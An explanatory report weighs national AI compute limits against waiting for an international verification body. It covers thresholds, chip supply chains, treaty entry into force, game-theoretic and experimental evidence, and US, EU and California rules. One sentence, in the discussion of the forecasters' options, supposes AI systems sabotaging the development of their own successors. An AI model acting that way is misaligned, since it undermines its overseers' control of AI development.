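# National limits on AI compute and an international body: which should come first?

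## The choice of order and where matters stood in December 2026

A government that wants to limit the computing power behind advanced AI can pass its own limit now or wait until an international body can check that rival states keep the same limit. If it acts now, its companies face a limit that competitors abroad may never share. If it waits, its companies carry on as before unless governments agree on an interim restraint, and nobody can be sure when the body will start work. States can also agree that their limits will all become binding when a specified event occurs, or they can proceed in steps. Governments have faced much the same choice over nuclear weapons, the ozone layer and the taxation of digital companies.

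### Compute, FLOP and thresholds

Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI systems. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at about 2 × 10^21 FLOP and GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25, ten thousand times as much.

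FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of a chip or a data centre. A cluster that performs 10^20 operations a second needs about 28 hours to reach 10^25 FLOP and eleven and a half days to reach 10^26, assuming every chip works at full speed, which real training runs do not achieve. Writers sometimes confuse this rate with the total number of operations. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, defines the FLOPs in American bills as operations per second, although those bills count the total.

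A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a legal duty, a licence requirement or a ban applies. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that lawmakers can set it in FLOP, which suits a training run, or in FLOP/s, which suits a facility. Regulators would rather regulate dangerous abilities directly, but according to Belfield, people often learn what a system can do only after its developer has trained or even released it, whereas a developer can estimate the size of a run before it starts.

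Compute is a rough proxy, and a fixed threshold goes out of date. According to *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, the compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months for a decade. At that pace it grows tenfold in about twenty months, so a threshold that catches only the largest models today will soon catch many more. Better algorithms, meanwhile, let developers reach the same ability with less compute, so a worrying model may fall below the threshold. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, from the research institute LawAI, therefore treats a threshold as a filter that prompts closer scrutiny and recommends a procedure for updating it.

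### Why limits fall on chips and data centres

Anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset at almost no cost, but chips are scarce and expensive, and they sit in buildings that draw a great deal of power. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) sums up the usual case for regulating chips, which is that compute is detectable, sellers and governments can deny access to it, and regulators can count it.

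Few firms make the hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, that three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and that the Dutch company ASML alone builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Belfield reports that many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three manufacturers worldwide, while each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59.

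Detection works well for large sites and badly for small ones. The research group Epoch AI, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It located the buildings for only 15% of the chips, though it looked only for the biggest facilities. Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips), mainly by their cooling equipment, but may miss smaller ones. A limit that only giant facilities could break is therefore much easier to police than one that a few racks of chips could break.

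### Reporting duties, licences and caps

National commitments on compute vary in strictness. A reporting duty requires a company to inform the government but leaves the company free to go ahead. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above a threshold, and cloud companies to report clusters faster than 10^20 operations per second with fast enough networking. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act goes somewhat further. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries systemic risk, and its developer must then assess and reduce the risks as well as report serious incidents.

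Under a licence requirement, the company must get permission, which the authority may refuse. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes how this could work for training. The developer notifies its government or an international body before a large run, and the firm that rents out the chips checks the notification before granting access. Registration could then become a condition of getting large amounts of compute. Belfield expects that notification could grow into advance approval, which regulators already require for rocket launches. One existing licence requirement on compute applies to exports. The US Treasury secretary said in November 2026 that Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip Chinese buyers could get under American licences (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

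A cap forbids everyone, however careful, from exceeding a set amount. It can limit the size of a training run, the number of chips in one place or the number of chips that factories produce. The draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, would restrict the scale of training to prevent the premature development of superintelligence.

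A rival would want to check different things depending on what a country commits to. For a reporting duty, the rival only needs to know that companies file truthful reports. For licences, it must also trust the licensing authority to refuse them when it should. For a cap, it must be confident that nobody in the country, including the government, is secretly exceeding it.

### Four orders

In the national-first order, a state adopts binding rules at home and then seeks an international body. The European Union is a small example, though it imposed duties instead of a cap. It adopted the AI Act in 2024 without making the 10^25 threshold depend on what anyone else did. Two years later the president of its Commission signed an appeal for governments to explore an international AI institution. LawAI's *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, describes a related approach that relies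 on domestic rules having effects abroad, either through control of the chip supply or because foreign companies and lawmakers adopt the same standards.

The institution-first order reverses this, so states bind themselves only once an international body is working. For example, a government might make a conditional commitment to ban training runs above 10^27 FLOP once an international agency can inspect data centres in every major AI power. Until then, its companies may train models of any size.

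In a joint start, each state's commitment depends on what other states do. Several governments accept the same obligation, and it becomes binding on all of them at once when an agreed event, the trigger, occurs. The framework by Scher and colleagues centres on a coalition led by the United States and China. If a treaty of that kind bound neither country until both had ratified it, the second ratification would be the trigger. The same treaty could create an inspectorate, so one need not exist beforehand.

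States can also proceed in stages, with each step making the next possible, as in a plan Belfield outlines. Governments would first require notification of large training runs, then risk assessments and audits of data centres. An international agency, built from the existing network of government AI safety institutes, would then monitor whether national rules meet a common standard. Later, a separate agreement would allow only states with certified rules to import the most advanced chips. The prospect of access to those chips would give governments a reason to regulate before the full system exists.

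These orders can overlap. A state might impose reporting duties alone, accept licences in stages and hold back a cap for a joint start.

### From signature to entry into force

A treaty passes through several steps before it binds any state, and a commitment can depend on any of them. States sign once negotiators have settled the text, normally to express support and an intention to continue toward ratification. Ratification is a state's formal consent to be bound, and it usually follows approval at home. In the United States, two thirds of the senators voting must agree before the president can ratify.

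Even after a country ratifies a treaty, the treaty may not yet bind it. The treaty's text sets the condition for entry into force, commonly a certain number of ratifications and sometimes ratification by named states. Once in force, the treaty binds only the states that have ratified it, so a rival that has only signed is not bound.

The interim rule is whatever restraint, if any, applies while states wait for the trigger. General treaty law imposes a weak one. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, a state that has signed subject to ratification must avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. It does not yet have to obey the treaty's limits. Governments can agree to more, such as a freeze at present levels or provisional application, which means following some or all of the treaty before it enters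 into force.

The interim rule matters for compute because the amount used in training grows quickly. A treaty might cap training runs at the size of the largest one on the day of signature, then take three years to enter into force. If training compute kept doubling every six months and no interim rule applied, the largest run would by then be 64 times the cap. Governments would have to decide what to do about models already trained above the cap, and about companies that had built data centres for runs the treaty forbids.

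### What it means for a body to be operational

A promise to act "once the international body is operational" is ambiguous, because an organisation can be operational in at least three senses.

In the narrowest, legal sense, an international body exists once the treaty that founds it is in force, though some bodies do not need such a treaty. LawAI distinguishes organisations with a founding treaty or charter, such as the World Health Organization, from small secretariats that help states carry out an existing treaty, and from informal groups such as the G7. An informal group can begin work within weeks, but it cannot oblige a state to open a data centre to inspectors.

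In a second sense, the body has staff, a budget and a programme of work. These do not guarantee inspections, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, found in Iran. The agency's statute has been in force since 1957, and it has trained inspectors and decades of practice. Yet in October 2026 its director-general told the Security Council that it could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material, according to The Straits Times' *UN nuclear inspectors see no evidence Iran repaired US-bombed sites* (2026). Iran was refusing inspectors access to most of its nuclear sites.

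In the most demanding sense, the body can carry out working inspections to verify that states are keeping their commitments to one another. For a cap on compute, Koopmanschap and Barten say inspectors must make sure that known facilities stay within the limit, that newly made chips go only to known facilities, and that no large stock of existing chips stays hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the threshold falls.

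Some of the methods already exist. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes physical visits to count chips as an established practice in export control, and suggests that checks developed for exports could later serve an international AI agreement. Checking what the chips compute is harder. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop secure meters inside the chips, plus four more years before they are widespread. The UN board reports that some experts think such hardware would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others think it is impossible. An AI agency might therefore be able to count the chips in a declared building years before it could confirm remotely what they were doing. A government that waits for "working inspections" would need to say which of these two abilities it means.

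### The position in December 2026

By December 2026 several laws imposed duties based on compute thresholds, including the EU's AI Act and statutes in California and New York, but no government had capped compute pending a treaty. European, American and British authorities relied on figures reported by developers, and Ansari found that none had an independent technical means of checking them. Treaties that would limit compute existed only as researchers' drafts, and no international body could verify AI compute. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the United States and China had agreed in September on a channel for handling AI-related incidents. The channel does not limit either country's training runs. The same month 22 leaders and ministers signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which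 asks UN members to "explore creating" an institution able to enable verification. It listed no American or Chinese leader among its signatories. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers published on 24 November, judged that the available mechanisms varied in maturity and that practical arrangements acceptable to both countries would take further research and testing.

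## Why waiting might prevent stalemate, and why it might cause it

Both sides of the debate over which should come first warn of stalemate. Those who would wait for an international body fear that a state that limits its own companies early will fall behind, give its rival no reason to follow, and eventually drop the limit. Those who want early national limits fear that governments will all wait for an international body and none will do enough to build it.

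### The case for waiting

A cap on compute slows the companies under it and leaves foreign competitors free to catch up. According to Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, participants in the AI race believe that coming second could mean annihilation in a war against an opponent whose AI gives it unassailable military dominance. A government that believes this may accept considerable risk at home to avoid second place.

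How much ground a state loses depends on how strict its limit is. The blog essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* looks at the American safety bills of 2025, which mostly require large companies to publish safety policies, test for dangerous abilities and report what they find. It estimates that the bills would add about 1% to the cost of a training run, or 2% if lawmakers later add outside audits and location checks on chips. The United States then had about ten times China's compute, so even with the 2% cost its developers could still train a model roughly 9.8 times as big as China's best. This answers the objection to reporting duties but not to caps, because if Washington capped training runs at the size of China's largest, American developers would lose the whole tenfold advantage in size. Another essay, *America First*, points out that the need for coordination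 rests on the premise that China could otherwise overtake the United States.

Waiting also preserves bargaining leverage. A government that has not yet limited its companies can offer to do so in exchange for the same promise from its rival. Once it has passed the limit, the rival gets the benefit without promising anything in return. *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations* gives this some support. Players took the roles of high and low emitters, and each type tended to demand more emissions for itself as the other type conceded more. Letting some players commit themselves in side deals before the main talks did not necessarily promote cooperation. In the same experiment, however, early, unconditional cuts by high emitters were important for meeting the global target efficiently. A state can also act early and keep something to trade, for instance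 by writing an expiry date into its law or by adopting reporting duties and delaying the cap. And a government can lose leverage while it waits if its lead in compute narrows, because a country with ten times its rival's compute has more to offer than a country with twice as much.

A more practical worry is that early rules will need rewriting. A state that legislates alone must choose a threshold and a way of counting FLOP, and an international body may later choose differently. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals whose thresholds for regulation range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold spread. But regulators will have to revise thresholds as algorithms improve, whichever comes first. The review cites a recommendation to do so as often as every couple of months, and notes that the EU's AI Act, President Biden's executive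 order and California's vetoed bill SB 1047 all gave an agency the job of updating the threshold. Replacing a licensing system, with its staff and procedures, would be much harder than changing a number, so this argument is stronger against early licensing than against early reporting requirements.

The hardest argument to answer is that a government that limits itself alone cannot be sure what its rival is doing. It has no inspectors in the rival's data centres, so nobody can disprove domestic critics' claims that the rival is cheating. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers prefer international agreements to domestic rules partly because the chip supply chain is global, so checking compliance will probably require international cooperation. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* contends that inspectors could already make unapproved training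 runs extremely hard to hide. But those inspectors would have to work on site, and a rival is unlikely to admit them without an agreement. A state acting alone can watch for very large facilities by satellite, but this gives it only partial assurance.

### The case against waiting

If each government waits for the other, neither acts. *A well-timed shift from local to global agreements accelerates climate change mitigation* describes two reasons why players in climate negotiations delay: they hope that others will develop the technology, or that rivals will invest first and give up a competitive advantage. An AI inspectorate adds a third reason, because it needs money, trained staff and access to secret sites, which only governments can supply. If a government doesn't have to limit compute until the inspectorate works, each year it withholds this support gives it another year without limits.

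Supporters of waiting can reply that nobody has to go first if all the limits take effect together. A joint start does solve this problem for the limits, but it doesn't get the inspectorate built unless governments also promise contributions and deadlines that apply before the limits are triggered.

A second difficulty is that an international body needs national regulators to work with. Inspectors compare what a state has declared with what they find, and a government that collects no figures from its companies has little to declare. The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose would rely on a network of national AI safety institutes to oversee audits. Some plans would copy the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. LawAI records the criticism that almost two decades of multilateral scientific assessments preceded that panel, and that AI has nothing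 comparable. National practice can supply some of the missing experience. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), four years of regulation in China have produced mandatory registration and testing of models without dramatically slowing innovation. A supporter of waiting can accept this and still oppose an early cap, since a state can gather data and train regulators without limiting the size of its companies' models.

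If limits depend on an international body, opponents can also delay the limits by obstructing the body. A company can argue that the inspectorate is not ready instead of defending dangerous training runs, and a hostile government can refuse funds or insist on unanimity. Opponents can obstruct national laws too. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* attributes weak American action against chip smuggling to corporate lobbying as well as poor funding. Negotiators can reduce the danger by setting a date on which the limits apply whether or not the body is complete, or by denying any single state a veto. Denying vetoes helps less with AI than with most subjects, because a cap that left out the United States or China would achieve little.

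The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that efforts to control AI are short of time, not of chips, energy or capital. During a long wait, training runs outgrow the cap that negotiators had in mind, and inspectors have more chips to trace. A small accident could also panic a government into much harsher rules. But waiting gives engineers time to improve inspection methods and researchers time to learn which systems are dangerous, so a later limit might be better aimed. Whether this outweighs the lost years depends on whether governments fund that work while they wait, and on whether it advances faster than AI.

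### A two-state example

Some of these arguments make different assumptions about what a state most wants. For example, suppose two states each choose whether to restrain AI development or continue it. The table shows the payoffs to one state, with higher numbers being better. The other state faces the same payoffs.

| What happens | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 4 | 4 |
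| Both continue | 2 | 2 |
| This state restrains alone | 0 | 0 |
| This state continues alone | 3 | 5 |

In both versions, both states do better if both restrain than if both continue. The versions differ in whether a state would rather continue when the other has stopped. In the assurance game, a state would rather share restraint (4) than race ahead alone (3), perhaps because it fears losing control of its own systems. In the prisoner's dilemma, it prefers to race ahead alone (5), perhaps because it expects a decisive military advantage.

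Let *p* be the probability that the rival restrains. A state that restrains expects a payoff of 4*p*. In the assurance game, a state that continues expects 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which equals 2 + *p*. Restraint is at least as good when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, or when *p* is at least 2/3. A government that puts the chance at 60% will therefore continue, even though it would restrain if it were sure its rival would too. If both governments think this way, both continue and each gets 2.

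In the prisoner's dilemma, a state that continues expects 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, where *p* is the probability that its rival stops. This is more than the 4*p* it expects from stopping, whatever the value of *p*. Setting an example can work in the assurance game by raising *p*, but not in the prisoner's dilemma, where the rival only learns that it can get 5 by continuing.

Suppose a state offers to restrain if and only if its rival does. If the rival continues, the state does too and gets 2, the same as it would have got by simply continuing. If the rival makes the same offer, both restrain and each gets 4, whereas a state that continued would get 2. The offer does worse than continuing only against a rival who restrains unconditionally in the prisoner's dilemma, where the state could earn 5 by continuing. This is the best argument for conditional commitment, but it assumes that the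 promises take effect together and that each side keeps its word.

A state might accept the bargain and then cheat. In the assurance game it has no reason to, because even undetected cheating earns 3 instead of the 4 from honest restraint. In the prisoner's dilemma, undetected cheating earns 5 instead of 4. If the rival discovers cheating with probability *d* and responds early enough to return both states to 2, cheating earns an average of 5(1 − *d*) + 2*d*, or 5 − 3*d*. This is no better than honest restraint once *d* reaches 1/3, so a verifying body would have to provide at least a one-in-three chance of detection in time for the rival to respond.

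The required one-in-three chance of detection depends on how much continuing alone is worth. If it were worth 10, detection would have to be 75% likely. Detection must also come early, because inspectors won't deter cheating if they find a secret training run only after the cheat has won the advantage. The argument for having inspectors before a cap is therefore strongest where governments see AI as a race with one winner.

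A penalty could deter a country from continuing, just as inspectors who trigger a return to racing could. With the payoffs in the table, a guaranteed penalty of more than 2 for continuing would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival did. The FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, uses a similar two-country example in a study of environmental treaties, but points out that no court can force a sovereign state to accept a punishment. A treaty must therefore be self-enforcing, which means that its members must find it in their own interest to stay in and to punish those who leave.

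### The price of delay

The payoffs don't account for time. Suppose, with all numbers here being illustrations rather than estimates, that unrestricted AI development carries a 3% risk of disaster every year. The risk over five years is then 1 − 0.97^5, or 14.1%. If national limits cut the yearly risk to 2%, the five-year risk falls to 9.6%, so waiting five years to adopt them adds 4.5 percentage points of avoidable risk. If the limits instead push work to a less careful rival and raise the yearly risk to 4%, the five-year risk rises to 18.5%, and the state would have done better to wait.

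The main question is therefore whether an early limit lowers or raises total risk once the rival has reacted. Suppose that companies at home account for 2 percentage points of the yearly 3% risk and the rival accounts for 1. A limit that halves the risk at home removes 1 point, so the total falls unless the rival's risk at least doubles in response.

Nobody has measured that response for a cap. Even for lighter rules, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that it is too early to know whether they help or hurt the US in the race. California's safety law SB 53, for instance, makes companies report how they protect their models from theft, which may also keep out Chinese spies. Tracking chips for safety reasons would hamper smugglers, and showing that America cares about safety might strengthen Chinese officials who care about it too. Some writers go further and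 claim that slowing American developers also slows Chinese ones. If they are right, even a strict domestic limit would be much less likely to raise the total.

The effect of national limits on negotiations matters as much as their effect on the rival's laboratories. Suppose that an international body takes five years to build and then cuts the yearly risk to 1%. A state that waits for the body without setting limits would face a risk of 18.3% over ten years. National limits that held the yearly risk to 2% for the first five years would reduce the ten-year risk to 14.0%. But if those limits gave away the state's leverage and the body never came, ten years at 2% would bring the risk back to 18.3%, cancelling the gain from acting early.

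### Why states stay out of treaties

Economists have studied self-enforcing treaties mostly in environmental policy, where the benefit is a public good, meaning everyone enjoys it whether or not they contribute. A country that benefits without contributing is a free rider. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) modelled treaties that any country may join or leave, and concluded that they can do little when many countries share the resource.

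The FAO study applies Barrett's model to ten identical countries that can each reduce pollution. Every unit of reduction benefits all ten, but the country that makes it bears the cost, which rises with the square of the size of its cut. With no treaty, each country considers only its own benefit and cuts pollution by 40 units, for a total gain of 38,000 across the ten. If each considered the benefit to all ten, each would cut 400 units and the total gain would be 200,000.

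Full membership does not last, however, because each country gains by leaving. Members act for their joint benefit, so the more members there are, the more each one cuts. With three members, each member cuts by 120 and earns 4,600, while each outsider still cuts by 40 and earns 6,200. An outsider that became the fourth member would earn 5,600, so it stays out. The treaty stops at three countries, and the total gain is 57,200, about 12% of the way from the total under no cooperation to the total under full cooperation.

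With only two countries in the model, both join. This result is encouraging for an AI agreement if only two states can train the most advanced systems, but discouraging if many can. Even the two-country result is of limited use, because the model assumes identical countries, which the United States and China are not. The FAO study reaches a similar conclusion when countries interact repeatedly. A few countries can sustain a treaty that achieves a great deal, but a treaty with many members tends to hold only where cooperation would gain them little.

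Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, found that cooperation is limited by the difficulty of deterring free riders, not of enforcing compliance. The worst a member can do by cheating is to behave as if it had left, so if the other members can credibly threaten a response that keeps it from leaving, the same threat will keep it from cheating. A government that puts the institution first and waits for an excellent inspectorate may therefore be working on the easier problem while its rival declines to join. But the threat only deters cheating that the other members notice. A secret data centre is much harder to notice than an open refusal to ratify, so for AI, deterring free riders may do less to secure compliance than it does in Barrett's model.

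### Treaties that need a minimum number of members

Negotiators can change the incentive to stay out by having a treaty take effect only when enough states have ratified it. If all ten countries in the example must ratify, a country that refuses keeps the treaty from taking effect and gets 3,800 instead of the 20,000 it would get by joining.

The other nine countries may not keep to the clause, though. Each would earn 16,600 by going ahead without the tenth, but only 3,800 by giving up. They would want to amend the treaty, and the tenth country has a strong incentive to wait until they do, because it would then earn 32,600 as a free rider. The threat to abandon the treaty is more believable between two states. In the two-state example, a government that restrains alone gets 0 instead of 2, so it would abandon the treaty if its rival refused.

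In *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009) model countries that set the minimum participation level themselves. In the model, countries choose a minimum that binds and a partial coalition then forms, which helps to explain why most environmental treaties have minimum participation clauses.

Laboratory groups don't always form the coalition that theory predicts. In McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund's *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (2011), groups voted on how many members a coalition would need. Each player then decided whether to join, and members had to contribute only if the coalition reached that number. In theory, players who care only about money should vote for the most efficient size and then form that coalition. Groups usually did so when efficiency required every player. When half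 the group was enough, coalitions formed in just over half the trials, and the efficient coalition formed in only 23%. In another 18%, everybody joined, although the extra contributions produced nothing. Even groups that had voted for the efficient size formed the coalition only about half the time.

The experimenters attribute this to a dislike of inequality. A coalition of half the group lets the other half profit for free, and some players gave up money to prevent that. The published version of the study, *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund, 2015), reports that players often deliberately blocked profitable coalitions. An AI treaty that needed only a few large powers could provoke the same resentment if other states with data centres benefited without accepting limits.

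### Experiments on "I will if you will"

A minimum-participation clause sets one condition for everybody, but Andreas Reischmann, an economist at Heidelberg, designed a scheme in which each participant sets its own. *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (Reischmann 2015) reports an experiment in which 195 people played in groups of five for 20 rounds. Each player had 10 points per round and could keep them or put them into a project that paid 6 points to every member of the group. A player always earned more by keeping the points, but if all five contributed, each ended up with 30 points instead of 10.

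In some groups, players chose only whether to contribute. In the others, each player could say how many other contributors it required, and a computer then chose the largest set of contributors that met everyone's conditions. If all five players required the other four to contribute, the computer made all five contribute. Having nobody contribute would also have met their conditions, but the computer had to choose the larger set. Governments that all promise to act "if others do" have no such rule unless they write one into a treaty, and without it they could all keep their promises while none of them acted.

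The two schemes did about equally well in the early rounds. In the second half, 93% of players contributed under the conditional scheme and 60% under the simple one. In another version, 20% of players, on average, gained nothing from the project, and nobody knew who they were. Among those who did gain, 81% contributed under the conditional scheme and 53% under the simple one. Reischmann and Oechssler (2018), in *The binary conditional contribution mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings*, report the same advantage and stress that players can make risk-free offers, since they need not contribute unless enough others do.

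The scheme has weaknesses that matter for treaties. It has many stable outcomes, including one in which nobody contributes because everybody has refused. If three players will each contribute only if three others do, and the remaining two refuse, nothing happens, even though the three could have gained by cooperating. In the version with hidden preferences, some players tried to free-ride near the end, and one withdrawal could bring down a whole group's contributions. The players also had 20 rounds to learn, and the computer carried out their promises. Reischmann (2015), in *Essays on the Conditional Contribution Mechanism for Public Good Provision*, notes that the scheme needs no institution that can force anyone to take part. But it does need a way to make participants keep their offers, and none exists yet for compute.

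*Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation* (Schmidt and Ockenfels, 2021) tested how much cooperation depends on enforcement and how much on the form of the promise. The 500 subjects negotiated in groups of four over contributions to a common project, and in the main experiment the four differed in wealth and in how much they stood to gain. Some groups negotiated individual commitments, with each player choosing only their own. Others negotiated a complex agreement, which set a separate figure for each player and which all four had to accept. In the remaining groups, each player proposed one minimum for everyone, and the lowest proposal became the rule. The table shows what the groups contributed, as a share of the best possible amount.

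| Form of commitment | With enforcement | Without enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 45% | 34% |
| Complex, a figure for each player | 48% | 34% |
| Uniform minimum for all | 83% | 52% |

The uniform minimum works because its rule makes each proposal a conditional promise. A player who raises the lowest proposal raises everyone's contribution along with its own, and no player can be bound to more than it proposed. Players who reached complex agreements achieved 87% of the best amount, but 57% of the negotiations failed. When the experimenters made all four players identical, so that equal shares were the obvious answer, the complex form did as well as the uniform one.

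Enforcement added 31 points to the uniform minimum, so a body that can hold states to a common limit would be very valuable. Yet the uniform minimum without enforcement (52%) still beat both other forms with enforcement. By analogy, governments might gain more at first from agreeing on a single compute threshold than from perfecting inspections of separately negotiated allowances. Schmidt and Ockenfels warn against drawing such conclusions too quickly, since their laboratory experiment left out many complications of real diplomacy. Cheating in the experiment also gained a participant only some money, whereas cheating on a compute limit could gain a state the lead in a technology that governments regard as decisive.

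They also doubt that 192 countries would agree on an ambitious minimum, because the least willing would set it. They suggest starting with a club of major powers and drawing others in later. In *Pathways to International Cooperation* (2004), the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal describe this as one of several gradual routes. Governments can instead begin with a broad treaty that requires little and make it more demanding over time, or adopt detailed but non-binding rules and turn them into law once they have tried them. States can start on any of these routes before a finished institution exists, but they may never move past the undemanding first step.

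## Should the United States limit AI at home before a deal with China?

The European Union and California have already passed laws that bind AI companies, without waiting for other governments. Both use a compute threshold to decide which companies have legal duties, but neither limits the size of a training run, so neither has tested whether one government can cap compute on its own. In 2026 the American debate moved on to limits that would slow AI development, and to whether Washington should impose them before it has an agreement with China.

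### The duties already in force

A developer whose model passes the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and may try to show that the model does not carry systemic risk. Under the AI Act's timetable, the duties that come with the threshold took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine developers took effect in August 2026. A company that meets these duties can train a model with 10^26 or even 10^28 FLOP.

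California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to AI models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European threshold. Companies above that threshold with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, and developers must report critical safety incidents to the state. A year after the law passed, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argued that California's choices in implementing it would affect AI governance around the world. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

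### Plan A and its authors' second thoughts

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year scenario of what the group thinks the United States should do. In it, an agreement with China comes before serious regulation at home. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, explains why. In the scenario, the American government sees AI slipping out of its control, but analysts keep warning that if the United States slows down alone, China will carry on and gain a dangerous advantage. The president therefore proposes a joint regime. China accepts, partly because it has similar fears and partly because it is losing the race and would prefer an enforced tie.

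Under Plan A, the United States and China start together. They first take joint control of the supply of new chips. They then trace existing chips through customer records and by looking for large data centres, which are visible because of their size, and move the chips to licensed sites that auditors from both countries can inspect. The project estimates that the search would find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret programme running on the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. The monitoring equipment would take one to two years to prepare. Both countries then raise a common ceiling on AI capabilities at the same time and rate.

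At the end of July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The signatories did not specify who should slow down first.

A week later, the forecasters reconsidered whether international coordination should come first, as it did in Plan A. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that "it may be good to start with domestic regulation" and then try to expand it into an international agreement. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, now also favours regulating at home and inviting China to match. The post offers four options, which its writers say took less than a week of work.

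| Option | Rule | Suggested figure |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies stop improving their best models, including unreleased ones | For example, 100% of compute goes to running models for outside users |
| Compute shares | Companies reserve minimum shares of compute for outside users and for safety research that they publish | For example, 70% for users and 25% for safety |
| Limit on automated research | Companies may use only older models to help develop new ones | Perhaps models that finished training at least 9 months earlier |
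| Risk limit | Independent assessors estimate the danger and the government sets a maximum | For example, less than 1% existential risk a month |

Lifland and colleagues would start with the simplest option and work towards the harder ones, choosing either the compute shares or the limit on automated research. They see the pause as a stopgap and say the government could skip it if catastrophic abilities still seem far enough away.

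The compute shares would leave 5% of a company's compute for everything else, including training better models. Auditors with access to the company would check that it kept to the shares. The company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the 25% reserved for safety research, which would discourage it from using that compute for valuable commercial work. Auditors would therefore not have to judge whether a project was really safety research. The government would measure how fast models were improving and adjust the shares.

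The nine-month rule is meant to address a different danger, that AI systems will speed up or sabotage the development of their own successors. The post favors the risk limit most in principle because it would reward companies for choosing safer methods, but warns that a malicious or incompetent government could misuse such subjective estimates. Its figure of 1% a month is also less strict than it looks, since a year at that level would carry an 11.4% risk of catastrophe.

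None of the four options caps the size of a training run, which affects what China could check. Satellites can reveal a large data centre but not what share of its chips is training new models. If the United States adopted the compute shares and invited China to match them, Chinese officials would have to rely on reports from auditors inside American companies. Publishing the safety research would reassure them somewhat, but it would also let Chinese developers use any findings that improved capabilities.

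### Would an American limit also slow China?

Lifland and colleagues justify the new order partly by arguing that a slowdown in the United States would slow China too. Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation, and could also steal models or research secrets. If American models improved more slowly, Chinese companies would have less to copy.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* tests this argument most fully, using estimates from several groups. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calculates that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead. It then estimates, from evidence such as DeepSeek's own experiments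 with distillation, that copying recovers about 6.5 of those months. The article suggests that following probably helps more than this, because followers can also buy last year's training data cheaply and learn about techniques that others have already shown to work.

The figures are less certain than their close fit suggests. Epoch dates models by their public release, but American companies often hold back their best models for months, so the article adds about two months to the American lead. If China is really nine months behind, and its compute shortage alone would put it 13 months behind, then copying has made up only four months, unless the institute underestimates the effect of the shortage. ChinaTalk itself calls the evidence on distillation scarce.

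Chinese companies try hard to copy American models. In February, Anthropic disclosed that it had found about 16 million exchanges with its models by Chinese distillers, 13 million of them by MiniMax, and in September it attributed a campaign of 151 million exchanges to Alibaba. Much of this activity was aimed at software engineering, the skill most useful for building the next AI system. But these counts don't show how much the copying helped, and the Chinese models might have improved nearly as fast without it.

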